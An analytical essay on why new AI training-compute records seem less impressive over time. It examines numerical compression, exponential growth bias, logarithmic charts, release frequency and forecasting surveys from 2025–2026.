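People who judge increases in dollars should have found each one far more impressive than the last. To people who treat thousands, millions and billions as equal steps, the jump from thousands to millions looks enormous, while OpenAI's extra $43 billion seems small. If a third of the public thinks this way, that third will see little difference between budgets in the tens of billions. This would explain some indifference to recent spending, but not why each record seems less remarkable than the last, because Grok 4's cost should have impressed this group more than GPT-4's.

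The ratios have also shrunk, so even someone with a perfectly logarithmic sense would have found the later rises less impressive.

### Twenty to one

*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether equal ratios have equal effects. In March 2020, 392 people each read about one American pandemic relief measure and rated from 0 to 100 how well it would address the economic damage. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion. Others read about a payment of either $1,200 or $24,000 per person.

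In both pairs, the larger amount was 20 times the smaller. The larger payment scored about 36 points higher than the smaller one, but the larger package scored only about 10 points higher. Gretchen Chapman, the senior researcher, concluded that people's sense of number is "more curved than a log function" (Kish, 2022, *Big Numbers Blur Policy Ambitions*). If so, a tenfold rise from $5 billion would impress people less than a tenfold rise from $5 million, which would help explain why new records seem less remarkable.

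But the ratings measured how effective people thought the money would be, not how large it felt. Most people know what $24,000 would do for a household, but few could say what $2 trillion would do for an economy. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues also warn against comparing the two pairs directly, since a national package pays for much more than cheques.

Their later experiments avoid this problem and show smaller effects. In one, 401 people learned the prices of eight government programmes under time pressure, then ranked them from memory. Those who had seen the cost per person put 19.2 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order, compared with 17.9 for those who had seen the national cost. In another, the researchers priced programmes in an invented unit, the "capitol dome", worth $20 million. Accuracy improved again, from 18.3 pairs to 19.9, so the benefit came from the smaller numbers, not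 from a familiar unit.

Measured in capitol domes, the cost of GPT-4's final training run was 3, Grok 4's was about 25, and OpenAI's planned computing for 2026 is 2,500. The growth is easier to see in this form, but a gain of one or two pairs in 28 suggests that large numbers make differences only somewhat harder to see, which is not enough to make people ignore a major record.

People can also learn to handle large numbers. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students who placed numbers on a line missed by an average of 12 millimetres at the scale of millions and 23 millimetres at the scale of billions. A class exercise with feedback reduced the error for billions to about the error for millions. Priyamvada Natarajan, an astronomer at Yale, told Nautilus that she probably has a better sense of the mass of the sun than of an ounce. People who plan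 data centres presumably develop a similar sense for billions of dollars. If new records also seem ordinary to them, compression is probably not the reason.

### Growth that people underestimate

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the classic experiments on exponential growth bias in 1975. They asked people to continue a rising series by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up from 1977, gives the example of an index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. The correct value for 1980 is 22,026.

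According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people in the 1975 experiments continued such series by multiplying, but by much too small a factor. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, their answers fitted a factor of about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. In the example, the index is multiplied by 2.7 each year. A person with a β of 0.2 would multiply it by 1.2 each year and expect about 400 in 1980.

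By the same rule, someone would perceive fivefold annual growth in training compute as 1.4-fold growth. Over three years, they would expect the largest training run to become 2.6 times as large, when the trend makes it 125 times as large. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

The exact numbers should not be applied to AI, because most people have never tried to extrapolate a series of FLOP figures. But people who err in the same direction, by underestimating growth, should find each new record larger than they expected for as long as the growth continues.

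The bias can also distort how people see past growth, and this is the only form of it that could make recent records seem small. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. Someone who remembered AI's growth in this way would overrate the early training runs and underrate the latest ones.

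The size of the error depends on how the growth is described. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) found a much smaller bias when people were told the doubling time instead of the growth rate. "Doubling every five months" should therefore give a better idea of the trend in training compute than "growing fivefold every year", although the two mean almost the same thing. Participants also vastly underestimated the effect of cutting the growth rate.

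### Records on a logarithmic chart

Researchers usually show training compute on a logarithmic axis, which may make records look unremarkable. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a chart of American coronavirus deaths and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one.

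*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, the researchers' summary for general readers, reports that 84 percent answered correctly with the linear chart and 41 percent with the logarithmic one. Guessing between the two weeks would have been right about half the time, so the logarithmic chart seems to have misled the people who saw it. Its curve was flattening even as weekly deaths rose. On a similar question about an invented disease, the regression results imply that about 92 percent were right with the linear chart and 10 percent with the logarithmic one. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

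People who saw the logarithmic chart predicted more deaths for the following week than those who saw the linear chart, an average of 71,250 against 63,429, but said they were less worried. The actual number was 54,256. The difference in worry is weak evidence, because it was statistically clear only after the researchers adjusted for people's other answers, and a Canadian study found no effect of the scale. A reader of the summary objected that the questions concerned changes over a single week, which are easiest to see on a linear chart. The researchers agreed that other questions might have favoured the logarithmic one.

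The result on comprehension applies fairly well to AI. On an axis with 20 centimetres for each tenfold increase, GPT-4 is 36 centimetres above GPT-3, and Grok 3 is 19 centimetres above Gemini Ultra, by Epoch AI's figures. Grok 3 therefore looks like the smaller advance, although it added about 20 times as many operations to the record as GPT-4 did. The result on worry is less relevant, because the coronavirus curve was flattening, while the trend in training compute was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

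A straight line is also easy to extend. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. People who follow AI through logarithmic charts can therefore see roughly where the next record will fall, so it doesn't surprise them much. But few people outside the field look at charts of training compute, so this can explain only specialists' reactions.

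### Getting used to it

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that people expect. In his example, people soon go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel.

This is an observation by a chief executive who was about to launch GPT-5, not a measurement. It also combines habituation with rising standards. A habituated person stops noticing the paragraph, while a person with higher standards still notices it but now compares it with a novel. Both react less strongly, but only the person with higher standards would be impressed again if a model wrote the novel.

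Researchers could test for habituation by showing the same model to people who had used its predecessors and to people who had not. If habituation is the cause, the newcomers should be more impressed. In August 2025, Wildeford estimated that about 98 percent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. He thought GPT-5 was a large improvement for these everyday users but only an incremental one for experts. This hints at the predicted difference, but the everyday users were also moving up from weaker models, which could explain it without habituation.

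### How people received GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

The reception of OpenAI's numbered models has a simpler explanation than these effects. The table lists what Wildeford says was new in each model, alongside the change in training compute.

| Step | Months between releases | Training compute | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 | about 160 times | Useful answers and some reasoning from a few examples |
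| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | about 67 times | Passing a bar exam, helping programmers |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 23 | 3 to 27 times | Widely considered a disappointment |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 5 | probably a decrease | Speed, price, ease of use, fewer false statements |

The later models do not test the claim, which concerns equal increases, because their increases varied widely in size. Enthusiasm fell as the increases got smaller. GPT-5 did not set a record in training compute, although its number led people to expect one. According to Wildeford, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had each implied a tenfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better methods.

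Compute cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the strongest reactions were to reasoning models, which used at most about 30 percent more training compute than their base models. Wildeford says that o1 and o3 shocked people, and that the o3 results OpenAI showed in December 2024 were well beyond what anyone had anticipated. He heard rumours that OpenAI had considered using the name GPT-5 for o1, o3 or GPT-4.5, and thought o1 would have deserved it most.

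Frequent releases also divide progress into smaller steps. GPT-5 scores 23 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that gain is equivalent to using about 400 times as much compute, more than the actual increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But customers had already used o1, o3 and several strong models from other companies, so they compared GPT-5 with those models instead of GPT-4.

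At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a company that waited 34 months between models, as long as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, would improve its score by about 40 points in one release. A company that released a model every month would improve by just over one point each time. Frequent releases could therefore make progress seem slow even to someone who understands the numbers perfectly and never gets used to rapid progress.

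### Models that are good enough

Many users may no longer be able to see the improvement in new models. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, GPT-5 only narrowly beat Google's Gemini for first place. Wildeford thinks votes on the site no longer distinguish the best models, because all of them are more than good enough for what a typical visitor asks. He compares the voters to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one.

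In roughly four comparisons out of ten, OpenAI's own testers did not prefer GPT-4.5 to the far cheaper GPT-4o. People who ask for a recipe or a polite email gain little from a model that is better at graduate-level physics.

But this does not explain why experts with difficult problems to try also saw only a modest improvement. Daniel Litt, a professional mathematician who tests models, did not find GPT-5 noticeably better at mathematics, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson did not think it was good at predicting elections.

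GPT-5 seemed a modest step to some specialists because they had predicted it. Even a large advance can seem unremarkable to people who expected it from past trends. Wildeford had forecast that GPT-5 would manage tasks of 2 hours and 54 minutes on METR's measure of task length, and the result was 2 hours and 17 minutes. He argued that the model disappointed only people with unrealistic expectations, since it was almost exactly on the existing trend.

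### Records that nobody announces

New records are less likely to surprise people when no one publishes them. Wildeford, for example, had to guess from GPT-5's response speed whether it was built on GPT-4.5. Later models may have passed Grok 4's total without anyone outside the companies knowing.

Most records in training compute since early 2025 have been secret, so the public has reacted mainly to what models can do, how much they cost to use and how much their makers spend in total. The secrecy also makes it hard to test whether records surprised people less and less over this period. But secrecy alone cannot explain why new records seem less remarkable, because GPT-4 made a strong impression even though OpenAI did not publish its training compute.

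### What people expected

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most were too low. They should have been about right if people had simply learned the trend, as Wildeford had. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
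|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
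| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

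The forecast for 2054 comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The survey covered problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a reward of $1 million each. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median researcher had expected. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

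Todd's explanation of his own errors only partly fits the psychology experiments. He says he did not fully appreciate that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. That is close to exponential growth bias. But he also doubted whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty and would have worked well if progress had slowed.

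Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and his scoring supports the view that critics were wrong to call such claims hype. Most of his questions concern benchmarks and revenue, where progress was fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment and economic growth by now. His own forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

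Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found much more accurate forecasts. The median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. Results exceeded the median on all three benchmarks, but the only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62 percent and models reached 82.

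The two surveys' forecasts for FrontierMath are hard to reconcile. Forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected 40 percent by the end of 2025, while most of the panel that Todd joined expected less than 32 percent a year later. The surveys may have covered different models or versions of the test, or one group may have followed AI more closely. Either way, "almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong.

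Both surveys asked people what they expected, not how they felt about the result, so neither measures surprise directly. But the forecasts are hard to reconcile with the claim that new records seem less remarkable. If most people expected much less than they got, the 2026 results should have surprised them more than earlier ones did. However, people are surprised that a forecast was too low only if they remember making it, and most people never made a forecast.

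### Reactions that have not faded

A cost figure can still cause a shock. Nvidia's share price fell after DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost became widely known. The figure was lower than almost everyone expected, and roughly a hundredth of what Grok 4's training run would cost a few months later. Investors reacted to a break in the trend of rising costs, which a larger run would have continued.

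Spending still made headlines in 2026, and many of those about Anthropic's prospectus featured its $895.4 billion in future commitments. On Landy's ladder, that is nine-tenths of the way from a billion to a trillion, while the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter is less than a hundredth of the way. People who have little sense of the difference between $10 billion and $50 billion may still be struck by a number close to a trillion.

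AI's results in mathematics in 2026 far exceeded what many people had thought possible. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Researchers who had not expected such results until the 2050s had little chance to get used to them beforehand.

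Reactions follow how far each model departed from expectations much more closely than how much compute was used to train it. For the GPT series, smaller steps between models, frequent releases and undisclosed training compute explain most of why reactions seem to have faded. People's tendency to compress differences between large numbers probably adds to the effect once spending reaches billions of dollars. Habituation is also plausible, but it can't be distinguished from rising standards or smaller improvements based on how these models were received.
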